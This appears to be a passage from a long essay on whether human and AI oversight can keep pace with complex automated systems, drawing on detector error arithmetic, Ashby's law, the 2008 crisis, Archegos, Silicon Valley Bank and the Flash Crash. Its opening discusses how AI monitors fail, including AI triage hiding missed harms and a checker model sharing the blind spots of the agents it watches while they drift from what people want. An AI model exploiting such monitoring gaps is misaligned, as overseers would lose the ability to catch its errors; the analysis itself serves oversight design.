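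Even good automated checks can leave people with a lot of work. Suppose AI systems make a billion decisions a year, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A detector catches 95% of the 100,000 harmful decisions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 95,000 true alarms and about a million false ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is real. Reviewing all the flags at five minutes each takes about 91,000 hours, or some 50 person-years. If the number of decisions grows 4.6-fold the next year and the error rates stay the same, reviewing that year's flags will take about 230 person-years.

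Most of this work comes from false alarms, so a detector that produced a tenth as many would cut the original workload from 50 person-years to nine.

AI triage is another way to reduce the human review load. A second AI reads the flagged cases first and dismisses those it judges harmless. If it passes on 90% of the real harms and 5% of the false alarms, people receive 85,500 real cases and about 50,000 false ones, which take them a little over six person-years to review. But the triage also dismisses 9,500 harms that the detector caught, so the number that nobody notices rises from 5,000 to 14,500.

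Reviewers can measure the triage error with fairly little work. About 1 in 100 of the dismissed cases is harmful, so a random sample of 2,000 should contain around 20 harmful cases and take 170 hours to read. The detector's misses are much harder to find, because only about 1 in 200,000 of the cases it never flagged is harmful. Finding 20 of those by random sampling would mean reading four million cases, which is more work than reviewing every flag. Planting known harms and counting how many the detector catches takes less work, but the planted cases have to resemble harms that nobody has thought of.

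These figures also assume that the two AI systems make different mistakes. A second detector that read all billion decisions and made independent errors would catch 95% of the 5,000 missed harms, leaving 250. If it ran on the same model as the first, it might miss nearly all of them again. Catalini and colleagues include this risk in a version of their model where AI checks AI. The cost of checking then falls as computing grows, which removes the original bottleneck. But if the checker tends to miss the same errors as the system it checks, the share of work that appears safe can hold steady while the agents drift from what people want. The severity of this problem depends on how closely the two systems' errors match, and Catalini and colleagues assume they match closely.

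Good automation can also reduce the skill of human reviewers. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers skilled. When the automated checker is better, an extra unit of human skill prevents fewer errors, so the organisation pays for less skill. The organisation in the model foresees this loss and still chooses it, so the result doesn't depend on complacency.

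In their illustration, a more informative checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. The organisation using it then stops routine practice. When the checker first fails, that organisation's reviewers catch only 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% in the organisation with the less informative checker. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods because retraining starts at once, but reviewers miss more errors in the decisions made in the meantime.

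Gan and Gan also consider letting the unaided reviewers raise more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, the reviewers catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure. The higher rate may be manageable for a small queue of important cases, but it would mean 200 million false alarms among a billion decisions.

The evidence on lost skill is more limited than the theory. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop may be due to lost skill, a change in the patients or a change in the doctors' effort. Some regulators already require practice. American reactor operators, for example, must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence.

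### Ashby's law and the outcomes that matter

The calculations so far treat every decision, or every tie between decisions, as something to analyse. A manager who wants only to keep certain outcomes within limits may need to analyse much less. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how much less in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and called the result the law of requisite variety.

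Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in. A regulator, such as a manager or a thermostat, responds to each disturbance, and the disturbance and response together produce an outcome. Suppose that under any single response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. For example, if the freight market can be in 1,000 conditions and the manager has 10 purchasing policies, at least 100 different outcomes remain possible, however well the manager chooses. To guarantee a single outcome, the manager would need 1,000 policies.

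An overseer does not always have to be as complex as what it oversees, because under the law, only differences in the outcome that the regulator is trying to control matter. If the manager cares only about keeping the shelves stocked within budget, hundreds of market conditions may call for the same response, and perhaps four responses are enough: buy now, buy later, change supplier or stop. Similarly, a thermostat with two settings can keep a room comfortable in widely varying weather, as long as the heater is powerful enough.

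In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Ashby and Roger Conant later proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system, though it can give one response to many different states. This result is narrower than the title suggests. The "model" is this matching of states to responses, and it can leave out every detail that makes no difference to the right response.

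The law requires overseers to have enough different responses, and enough information to choose among them. Suppose a market regulator finds that the retailers' agents jointly squeeze small suppliers, but it can only ban purchasing agents or allow them. Even with perfect analysis, it could stop the squeeze only by banning the agents, which would also stop everything else they do. It needs finer powers, such as limits on how often agents reprice. Alternatively, it can reduce the disturbances, as the railways did by adopting standard time zones.

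Overseers also have to know which outcomes matter. A regulator that watches only consumer prices won't respond to the squeeze. And Ashby's law covers only control, which is less than comprehension.

### When checking is easier than doing

If people can state exactly what a good result is, checking a result can be far easier than producing one. For example, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number in a practical amount of time, but it can check a proposed pair with a single multiplication.

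Computer-checked proofs use the same asymmetry. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, a small program checks whether each step follows from the rules. A proof can be thousands of pages long and come from an AI that nobody understands, and the program will still reject it if any step fails. People need to trust only the small program, but they also have to read the statement of the theorem to check that it means what they intended.

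Long before AI wrote proofs, machine checking worked for proofs that nobody could follow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through more than a thousand cases. Some mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that no person could read in full. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker could verify from beginning to end, which made the theorem more certain but didn't make the cases easier to follow.

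Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification. They contrast it with shaky verification, where people use something before they can check it, as they did with the drug thalidomide and the complex mortgage securities sold before the 2008 crash. They argue that easy verification is enough for safe use, and this is a good argument wherever someone can write down the whole requirement.

Software can check on every deal that accounts balance, that the payment stays under a limit and that every agent has a registered owner, because these rules are easy to specify. But nobody can state as a theorem that the market as a whole is working well. The right price of packaging depends on what thousands of firms need and what they would give up to get it, and people use markets largely because no one has that information in one place. If someone could write out the correct allocation to check the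 market against, there would be little need for the market.

A benefits system begins with written rules, but software can fully check only some of them. It can check whether an office applied an income limit correctly. It can't settle in the same way whether two people live together as a couple, or whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment. Legislators leave such terms open on purpose because they can't foresee every case. The recorded facts can also be wrong. A program can prove that a payment follows from the recorded income even if the record belongs to somebody else. A system can also apply every rule correctly and still keep away the people it exists to help, for example because the form is too long. To check for that, someone has to decide what the system is for, and voters disagree about it.

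Even a clear requirement may take too long to check. Catalini and colleagues note that a programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was good. Computer scientists have also proved that, under certain assumptions, checking financial derivatives can be computationally intractable.

### Sellers who gain from complexity

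So far, k and the cost of analysing a deal have been properties of the operations, but someone who gains from opacity can raise them. The economist Bruce Carlin modelled this in *Strategic Price Complexity in Retail Financial Markets* (2009) to explain why firms charge very different prices for nearly identical financial products, and why prices can stay high even with many competitors.

In Carlin's model, several firms sell the same product, and each chooses a price and how complicated to make that price. Customers who can compare the prices buy from the cheapest firm, and the rest pick a firm at random. The more complicated the prices are, the fewer customers can compare them.

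Suppose customers will pay up to $100 above cost. In the simpler pricing game that Carlin's model builds on, the firms' average profit per customer is $100 multiplied by the share of customers who can't compare prices. If 60% can compare, the firms make $40 per customer. If complexity lowers that 60% to 30%, they make $70.

Some firms gain from better-informed customers and others lose, though. A customer who picks at random has a one-in-ten chance of choosing any given firm, while one who compares prices chooses the cheapest. So a firm gains only if its chance of being the cheapest is above one in ten. In Carlin's equilibrium, firms with low prices keep them simple and firms with high prices make them as complicated as they can. When more competitors enter, each firm is less likely to be the cheapest, and firms tend to add complexity.

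Carlin didn't model AI advisers, but the same incentive applies. If advisers let more customers find the cheapest product, expensive firms lose sales and have more reason to complicate their prices, which they can use AI to do. In the coverage model, if each unit becomes q times harder to analyse every year, coverage changes by a factor of b/(qaᵏ) a year. If q also reached 13, the added difficulty would cancel the entire price fall.

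Sellers don't always respond to better analysis by adding complexity. Complexity also costs them money through billing errors, disputes and staff who can't explain the product, and firms will stop adding it once those costs exceed what confused customers bring in. Some kinds of complexity also stop confusing customers, because software can calculate a price from 4,000 conditions about as easily as from forty if the facts are known. The seller then has to make the price depend on something the customer can't know in advance, such as how often they will miss a payment or how the seller will use its discretion. A regulator can forbid such terms or require all firms to quote a price for the same standard cases.

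Customers can also make opacity unprofitable by assuming the worst. If their advisers treat any price they can't work out as the full $100, a firm that charges $60 in complicated terms loses customers to one that charges $70 in plain terms. Every firm that charges less than $100 therefore has a reason to simplify its terms. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, which applies to sellers who can prove how good their product is.

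It works only if the advisers recognise what they can't price, take no commission from the sellers, and serve customers who can refuse a deal. A small supplier that depends on one large retailer may have to sign the rebate schedule anyway.

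## Structured finance and its supervisors before and after 2008

The securities that banks built from home loans before 2008 had both features that the formal models warn about. Each new kind of security depended on many more loans than the last, and some sellers earned more when buyers couldn't follow the terms. Nobody had today's AI to analyse them, so the episode can't show whether AI-assisted analysis keeps up. But investigators have since examined the records in detail, which makes it possible to ask how far complexity was to blame.

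### From home loans to CDO-squareds

A bank pools home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments, known as mortgage-backed securities or mortgage bonds. It divides the claims into slices, called tranches, and pays them in order. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans of $1 million each, and a borrower who defaults pays nothing. The senior slice gets the first $80 million that comes in, and the junior slice gets the rest. The senior slice loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

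Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain that when the junior slices of a loan pool absorb losses first, many of the other slices can be far safer than the average loan in the pool. But their safety depends on the estimated chance of default. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans and its senior slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, the senior slice loses money less than once in 1,000 times. If the chance is 15%, it loses money about one time in 15. If falling house prices raise every borrower's chance to 30%, it almost certainly loses money.

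The middle slices were harder to sell, so banks set up collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which bought middle slices from many mortgage bonds and divided the income into slices again. Hardie and MacKenzie (2014), in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*, describe a typical case. In each mortgage bond, a slice worth 3% of the total was rated BBB, a middling grade, and only a 1% slice below it would absorb losses before it did. A CDO bought these BBB slices, and 76% of what it then sold had the top rating, AAA.

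The CDO's AAA rating assumed that the BBB slices wouldn't all fail together. Leaving aside some extra safeguards in the deals, each slice would be worthless once its own pool had lost 4%. If every pool lost 4%, the whole CDO would be worthless, including the AAA part. An analyst could work this out from the design without reading about any of the loans.

A CDO-squared repeats the process with slices of CDOs. Hardie and MacKenzie, who interviewed 90 people in and around the market, compared three real deals. They assumed that an investor borrows $100 million to buy the AAA slice with the highest return.

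| | Mortgage bond | CDO | CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return after borrowing costs | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Loans underneath | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19,600,000 |
| Return per loan | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

Investors must pay for any analysis out of their return, which grows much more slowly than the number of loans. However, the two larger loan counts are estimates that ignore overlap. By the same method, a security built from 50 CDO-squareds would contain 980 million loans, far more than existed in the United States, so the same loans must have been counted more than once.

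### The cost of reading and calculating

In *Rethinking the financial network* (April 2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated how much a diligent investor in a CDO-squared would have to read. He assumed a 300-page prospectus for the CDO-squared, 300 pages for each of the 125 CDOs beneath it, and 200 pages for each of the 150 mortgage bonds beneath each CDO, and arrived at 1,125,000,300 pages.

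Haldane's formula mistakenly multiplies the pages about CDOs by the pages about mortgage bonds. Adding them gives 3,787,800 pages from the same inputs. At two minutes a page, that is about 70 years' work for one person, compared with some 20,000 years for Haldane's figure. Overlap between the CDOs would reduce the total further, but it would still be far too much to read for an investor with a few days to decide.

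AI has made the reading cheap. At 600 tokens a page, 3.8 million pages come to about 2.3 billion tokens. At a price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read them all for around $2,300, far less than the $1.3 million return.

However, a prospectus doesn't tell the investor what a slice is worth. Many analysts estimated this with a program called Intex, which calculates what a slice will pay under assumptions about things such as default rates and interest rates. People in the market told Hardie and MacKenzie that a run took minutes for a mortgage bond and hours for a CDO, if the analyst modelled the individual loans. Good risk estimates needed a million runs, which at three hours each would have taken a thousand machines four months. Buyers often had a day or less, so they made a handful of runs instead, or treated each slice as if it were an ordinary company's bond with the same rating.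 Some CDOs also bought slices of each other, and these "circles" made even one run practically impossible.

Complexity did outgrow analysis here, or at least the analysis that investors would pay for. The CDOs also drove out some of the specialist investors who had understood the loans. These specialists used to buy the BBB slices of mortgage bonds, and earned enough from them to examine the loan records. Buyers of the safer slices relied on that work. CDO managers, who accepted lower returns and decided faster, replaced the specialists but did not do the same analysis.

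### Bad loans that buyers can't find

Faster computers would have shortened the Intex runs, but they may never solve the problem described in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012).

In their model, a bank sorts its loans into classes, such as loans to people in one state with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", whose loans will all default. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many there are. The bank packs the loans into many CDOs and publishes which classes are in each. Buyers also know the default rate for good loans, so nobody can blame a bad risk model.

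In the simplest version, a CDO pays a fixed amount unless too many of its loans default. Suppose it holds 100 loans from different classes, each good loan has an even chance of defaulting, and the limit is 65 defaults. Without lemons, which are loans certain to default, the CDO fails to pay about one time in 1,000, but 30 lemons raise that to almost half the time. In a CDO with 10,000 loans and a limit of 5,150 defaults, 300 lemons, or 3% of the loans, have the same effect.

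Lemons do little harm if the bank scatters them at random. A dishonest bank concentrates them in some of the CDOs, putting just enough in each to make it likely to fail. Buyers can't recognise the lemons, but they can look for a group of CDOs that share suspiciously many classes. In a graph with a line from each CDO to every class in it, such a group forms a dense subgraph, which is a part of the graph with unusually many lines.

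A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible patch of the network and refuse to buy if any was dense. CDOs would then protect buyers from most of the harm that lemons do. But Arora and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random network from one with a planted dense patch. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove that, under this assumption, the bank can rig the CDOs in a way that no buyer with realistic computing power can detect, and that the lemons can then cost buyers more than they would have if the buyers had bought the loans directly.

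Honest banks suffer too, because buyers who can't rule out a trap will offer less. In an example with made-up figures, this distrust costs the seller about 6.2% of the portfolio's maximum value if it sells the loans directly. The cost falls to 2.3% with CDOs that buyers can check fully, but rises to 8.5% with CDOs they can't.

Adding computers doesn't help much, because the search grows exponentially. There are more than 10⁸⁴ ways to choose 50 suspect classes from 1,000, and a bank can easily add more classes. Better disclosure doesn't help either, because the model already assumes that every CDO's contents are public. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the bank cheated them even after they have lost their money.

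Nobody has proved the assumption about algorithms, and it is more specific than the conjecture that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are much easier to check than to solve). Cryptographers have proposed codes based on a similar problem, which suggests they think it is hard, but someone, or an AI, could still discover a clever algorithm that solves it. The theorem also describes what happens as portfolios grow very large, so it doesn't establish that any real portfolio from 2006 was impossible to check. The result is less alarming for ordinary CDOs, whose senior slices lose value gradually. If honest CDOs passed 1% of the loss from lemons on to buyers, rigged ones would pass on roughly 10%.

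*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) shows that changing the contracts can remove the problem. The bank has to assign loans to CDOs in a prescribed pattern, though it can still choose where in the pattern to put its lemons. The pattern is an expander graph, in which any small group of loans is spread over nearly as many CDOs as possible, so the lemons can't be concentrated in a few CDOs. For example, if each loan belongs to 20 CDOs and every small group reaches at least 19 different CDOs per loan, the bank can do at most a tenth of the damage that a simple worst-case calculation allows. Buyers only have to check that the bank used the pattern, which is easy. Zuckerman suggests that a regulator could require the pattern, or that honest sellers could adopt it to attract customers.

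There is little evidence that banks hid lemons in this way before 2008. In a plainer account of their work, Arora and colleagues mention Abacus, a CDO for which Goldman Sachs allegedly let an investor who was betting against it help choose the mortgages. Two banks lost almost $1 billion on it. But hiding who had chosen the mortgages was enough to fool those buyers. Hardie and MacKenzie point out that banks lost large sums on AAA slices of their own CDOs, which they would hardly have kept if they had known where the lemons were. Arora and colleagues themselves think that faulty risk models probably explain the mispricing. Their theorem is more useful as a warning that full records and powerful AI may not expose every trick.

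### Complexity that paid

Carlin's model predicts that expensive sellers will complicate their prices, and some evidence for this comes from products that European banks sold to households. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) analysed the text of 55,000 payoff formulas from 2002 to 2010 and measured complexity mainly by counting the features in each formula. A product that pays half of any rise in a share index has a simple formula. The formula becomes more complex if the product also caps the gain, ends early when the index reaches a certain level, and returns less than the original investment if the index ever falls by 40%.

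Products became more complex over the period. The more complex ones tended to advertise higher returns and carry more risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Célérier and Vallée (2015) report that these products also performed worse for buyers and were more profitable for the banks, which earn a markup by charging more than a product is worth at issue. Banks issued more of the complex products when interest rates were low and an advertised 8% return looked especially attractive.

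This suggests that banks chose complexity because it sold, though they may not have wanted to confuse people. A bank can offer 8% when safe investments pay 2% only if the buyer takes some risk, and writing that risk into the formula makes it longer. Some of the markup may also pay for the work of designing the product. In either case, an AI adviser that told buyers how often they would receive the 8% would remove much of the appeal.

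Regulation can also encourage complexity. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011), the economist Edward Kane described a cycle in which banking rules lead to avoidance and lobbying, which lead to new rules. For example, American law once limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits. When inflation rose in the 1970s, savers moved their money to new funds that the limits didn't cover, and from 1980 Congress phased the limits out. In an earlier paper, *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane argued that bank managers adapt faster than the agencies that regulate them. Rapid change widens this gap and can overwhelm the rules.

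Miller (2023), in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*, describes an American rule that took effect in 2002 and reduced the capital banks needed to hold AAA-rated CDO slices. A bank generally needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of home loans, but only $1.6 million for $100 million of these slices. Regulators meant to match capital to risk, but the rule also gave banks a reason to turn loans into slices.

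AI could speed up both sides of Kane's cycle. A bank can use it to look for loopholes, and an agency can use it to find them before publishing a rule. But the agency still has to consult the public, vote and perhaps defend the rule in court, while the bank can start selling a new product at once.

### What supervisors knew before the crash

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis, concluded in 2011 that it had been avoidable. The FCIC found that regulators had often had ample power to act and had chosen not to use it. A 1994 law, for example, allowed the Federal Reserve to set standards for all mortgage lenders, but the Fed didn't adopt broad rules until July 2008. The FCIC also found many earlier warnings about predatory lending and mortgage fraud.

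Only six of the ten commissioners, all appointed by Democrats, endorsed the report. Three of the other four put more emphasis on a worldwide credit bubble, and one blamed American housing policy. It is also easier to call the crisis avoidable once everyone knows which warnings were right. But a regulator doesn't need to predict a crash to see that lenders shouldn't make loans without checking the borrowers' incomes.

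Supervisors misunderstood CDOs and were confident enough in their explanation to stop asking questions. According to the FCIC, they recognised before the crash that CDOs could concentrate risk instead of spreading it, but concluded that Wall Street knew what it was doing. When they warned banks about complex financial products in 2006, they left out mortgage bonds and CDOs because they thought the risks were well understood. Awrey, a legal scholar, traces a similar failure in the regulation of derivatives to a widespread belief that markets correct themselves.

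### The rating agencies, AIG and Lehman

The agencies that rated CDOs had too much to analyse. At the peak in 2006, Moody's rated more than two new CDOs every working day. But the agencies' worst error was to assume a correlation of only about 0.3 between failures of the BBB slices, because the ratings depended on that figure. Hardie and MacKenzie found that a small group at one agency had examined the underlying loans and estimated a correlation of about 0.8. The group wasn't responsible for CDOs, and its estimate had no effect. So at least one agency could have understood the risk much better with the staff it had. Since the banks that sold the CDOs also paid for the ratings, the agencies had little incentive to make them stricter.

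AIG, an insurance company, had guaranteed about $79 billion of mortgage-related securities through credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Many of the swaps required AIG to hand over cash as soon as the securities lost value, even if nobody had defaulted. Several senior executives, including the chief risk officer, told the FCIC that they hadn't known about this term until the demands for cash began in July 2007. Valuing the securities was hard, but the executives could have learned about the term by reading the company's contracts carefully.

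The investment bank Lehman Brothers hid how much it owed. It regularly borrowed cash by handing over bonds and agreeing to buy them back a few days later. At the end of a quarter, it recorded some of these deals as sales and used the cash to pay off other debts, so that it appeared to owe less. Soon afterwards it borrowed again to buy the bonds back. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, found that this had removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet in the second quarter of 2008. He told Congress that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, had known that Lehman was exceeding its own risk limits and counting money as readily available when it wasn't.

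Finding out what had happened at Lehman was much harder than understanding it. The firm had more than 2,600 software systems, and Valukas estimated that its electronic records would fill about 350 billion pages. He and his team used search terms to select about 40 million of those pages, and took over a year to produce a report of about 2,200 pages. AI would probably make this work much faster, though no supervisor would have had time for it in the week before Lehman failed.

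Ignorance did the most damage after Lehman failed. Investors believed the bank was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, according to Haldane, and other banks stopped lending because they didn't know who would bear the losses. The net payouts were only about $5 billion. The larger figure included contracts that cancelled each other out, so it was a poor estimate of the losses, but most people had nothing better. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which processed trades, already had central records of many of these contracts. In October 2008 it used them to announce that net payments on contracts insuring Lehman's debt would be around $6 billion. Better use of those records could have prevented at least some of the panic.

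Supervisors examined banks one at a time and knew little about the ties between them. Haldane compared their information to a map of the electricity grid that shows the power stations but not the power lines. He thought they might have found AIG by starting with any large bank and tracing its counterparties, then theirs, and so on. In early 2007, few of the largest institutions were more than two or three steps from such a bank. A supervisor who follows the biggest ties doesn't have to analyse every pair of firms.

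### Trade reports, identifiers and clearing houses

In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all privately negotiated derivatives to central databases called trade repositories, and that standard contracts should go through clearing houses. Regulators later introduced the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for each company that trades. Lehman had consisted of nearly 3,000 legal entities in about 50 countries, so the other party to a contract couldn't always tell from the name which entity owed it money.

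In the first years of trade reporting, regulators collected data that they couldn't always use. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan, one of whom was known as the London Whale, lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The next year Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the American derivatives regulator, said that its staff still couldn't find the Whale's trades in their files, because companies had reported the same information in different formats. In Europe, both parties to a derivative have to report it, and in 2021 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said that repositories couldn't match the two reports for nearly half of open contracts. AI may be good at cleaning up such records, but it can't recover a trade that neither side reported.

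Clearing houses simplify the market itself. When two firms agree on a trade, the clearing house becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. Fifty firms that all trade directly with each other have 1,225 ties, but only 50 if they trade through a clearing house. In the coverage model, this can lower the exponent *k* from 2 towards 1.

Haldane reports a simulation of how a clearing house reduces uncertainty about the price of a credit default swap. The buyer is very uncertain about the seller's ties to other firms, each of which has a 10% chance of defaulting. When the seller has 50 counterparties, the range of reasonable prices is 0.87 percentage points wide. A clearing house reduces that range to zero, but only because the simulation assumes that the clearing house can't fail. In reality it can, so supervisors now have one very large risk to understand instead of many smaller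 ones, which seems an improvement if they watch it closely.

### Archegos and Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2021 the collapse of Archegos, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, cost its banks more than $10 billion. Archegos had used swaps to bet on a few companies' shares. The banks owned the shares, so Archegos didn't have to disclose its positions publicly. Each bank could see only its own swaps with Archegos, and Archegos misled the banks about the total, which exceeded $160 billion at its peak. In 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud.

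Archegos's bets were simple, but nobody had added them up. A central record with reliable identifiers would have helped. Congress had ordered one for such swaps in 2010, but firms didn't have to start reporting them to the SEC's repositories until November 2021. Europe already collected reports, and ESMA showed in *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) that they had captured the rapid growth and concentration of Archegos's positions, but it did this analysis after the collapse.

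More data wouldn't have been enough to prevent Credit Suisse's loss of about $5.5 billion on Archegos. The bank's staff knew that Archegos was far over its risk limits, and a report by the law firm Paul, Weiss found that managers had failed to act on many warning signs. The bank had earned only about $17.5 million from Archegos in 2020, which was little for the risk it took.

Silicon Valley Bank failed two years later because of a risk that an accounting student could explain. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. When rates rise from 1.5% to 4%, an existing ten-year bond loses about a fifth of its value. According to the bank's public annual report, its largest group of bonds was worth about $15 billion less at the end of 2022 than their value on its balance sheet, and its total equity was only about $16 billion.

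Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed its interest-rate risk. When it failed, they had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. In its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve said that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the dangers as the bank grew, and hadn't forced it to fix the problems they did find. Then customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next morning. Even supervisors who understood the bank perfectly would have been too late unless they had acted months earlier.

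The post-2008 reforms address the problem that Archegos exploited, but they do little about supervisors who see a risk and wait to act. AI analysis probably has the same limitation. It could have added up Archegos's swaps in seconds if someone had collected them, but at Silicon Valley Bank it would mostly have added one more finding to the 31 that supervisors had already made.

### Finance for AI itself

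Supervisors now face a similar question about how AI is financed. The Bank of England has warned that the AI industry increasingly relies on debt, and that ties among its companies and lenders could spread losses through the financial system. Some of this financing is circular, which makes it harder to follow.

Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. Each contract may be easy to read, but the chip maker's sales then depend partly on its own investment, much as CDOs in a circle depended on each other. Trade repositories record derivatives, so they would not cover most of the private loans, leases and purchase commitments in such a loop. To see the whole loop, a supervisor would have to ask the companies for those contracts, preferably while the companies can still raise money.

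## Automated trading and the reconstruction of market events

A supervisor has months to trace loans among AI companies, whereas trades in stock and futures markets can take fractions of a second. Programs in those markets have traded with each other at that speed for about two decades. Most of them follow fairly simple rules and aren't AI agents of today's kind, but no other industry has such a long record of machines interacting at high speed, or of people trying to work out afterwards what the machines did.

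### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The collapse began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, buyers had withdrawn more than half of the E-mini orders they had in place that morning.

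At 2:32 a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the investor was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which said it hadn't meant to disrupt the market.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts. At about 2:41 they started selling as well. Soon they were mostly trading contracts with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their total holdings rose by only about 200.

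The selling program couldn't distinguish repeated trading of the same contracts from real demand. Suppose trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000. A program with a 9% target then sells 4,500 contracts a minute instead of 900, even if the extra volume comes only from traders reselling the same contracts to each other. The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

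Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms' systems had paused because the prices looked wrong, and some firms stopped trading while their staff checked the data. Sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids at absurd prices that nobody expects to use. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders went to other venues, according to CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures market. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover.

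Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' value moments earlier. The exchanges cancelled those trades. About 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

### Five months to a report, five years to a charge

Twelve days after the crash, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They had found no sign of a typing error or hacking, but couldn't yet say what had caused the crash. Their final report came out on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

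The final report blamed a combination of the large sale, the high-frequency traders' reaction to it and the withdrawal of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The crash is close to a pure case of interactional opacity. The selling program followed one short rule that anyone could have understood in isolation, but it became dangerous because the program and other traders were reacting to each other.

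Ordinary care could still have helped. Less than a year earlier, the same investor had used several programs and some manual trading to make a sale at least as large, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. A minimum price in the new program would have slowed the sale even if no one foresaw how other traders would behave.

Researchers then disagreed about which event in the sequence mattered most. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used CFTC records that identified every account trading the E-mini. They found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the previous three days. These traders normally held only a few thousand contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, point to a break in the trading that links markets.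 Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than a fund tracking the same index, traders buy the E-mini and sell the fund, which brings in buyers from the stock market. Those trades largely stopped shortly before the steepest fall.

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. On 6 May 2010 his program kept up to about $200 million of sell orders just above the market price, and it changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. At times these orders made up over a fifth of all visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

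Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, before the worst of the fall, and many researchers doubt that he did much to cause it. Prosecutors said only that he had contributed. But the official report hadn't mentioned him, although the exchange had the records of his orders and had already written to him about some that he had cancelled. So he was missed partly because a known suspicion wasn't followed up.

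The explanations are compatible, but each implies a different remedy. If the sale was the main cause, sellers need price limits. If the link between markets failed, exchanges need to coordinate their pauses, and if the fake orders mattered, regulators need to catch spoofers sooner. By the autumn of 2010, people had a good account of what happened, but they still don't agree on what would have prevented it.

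### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

A similar event occurred on 15 October 2014 in the market for American government debt, one of the largest in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the interest rate on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose back, so the bonds' price rose and fell by roughly 1.4%. Rates had varied more within a single day only three times since 1998, each time because of a major policy announcement. The only news on 15 October was some disappointing retail sales figures, released an hour before the swing.

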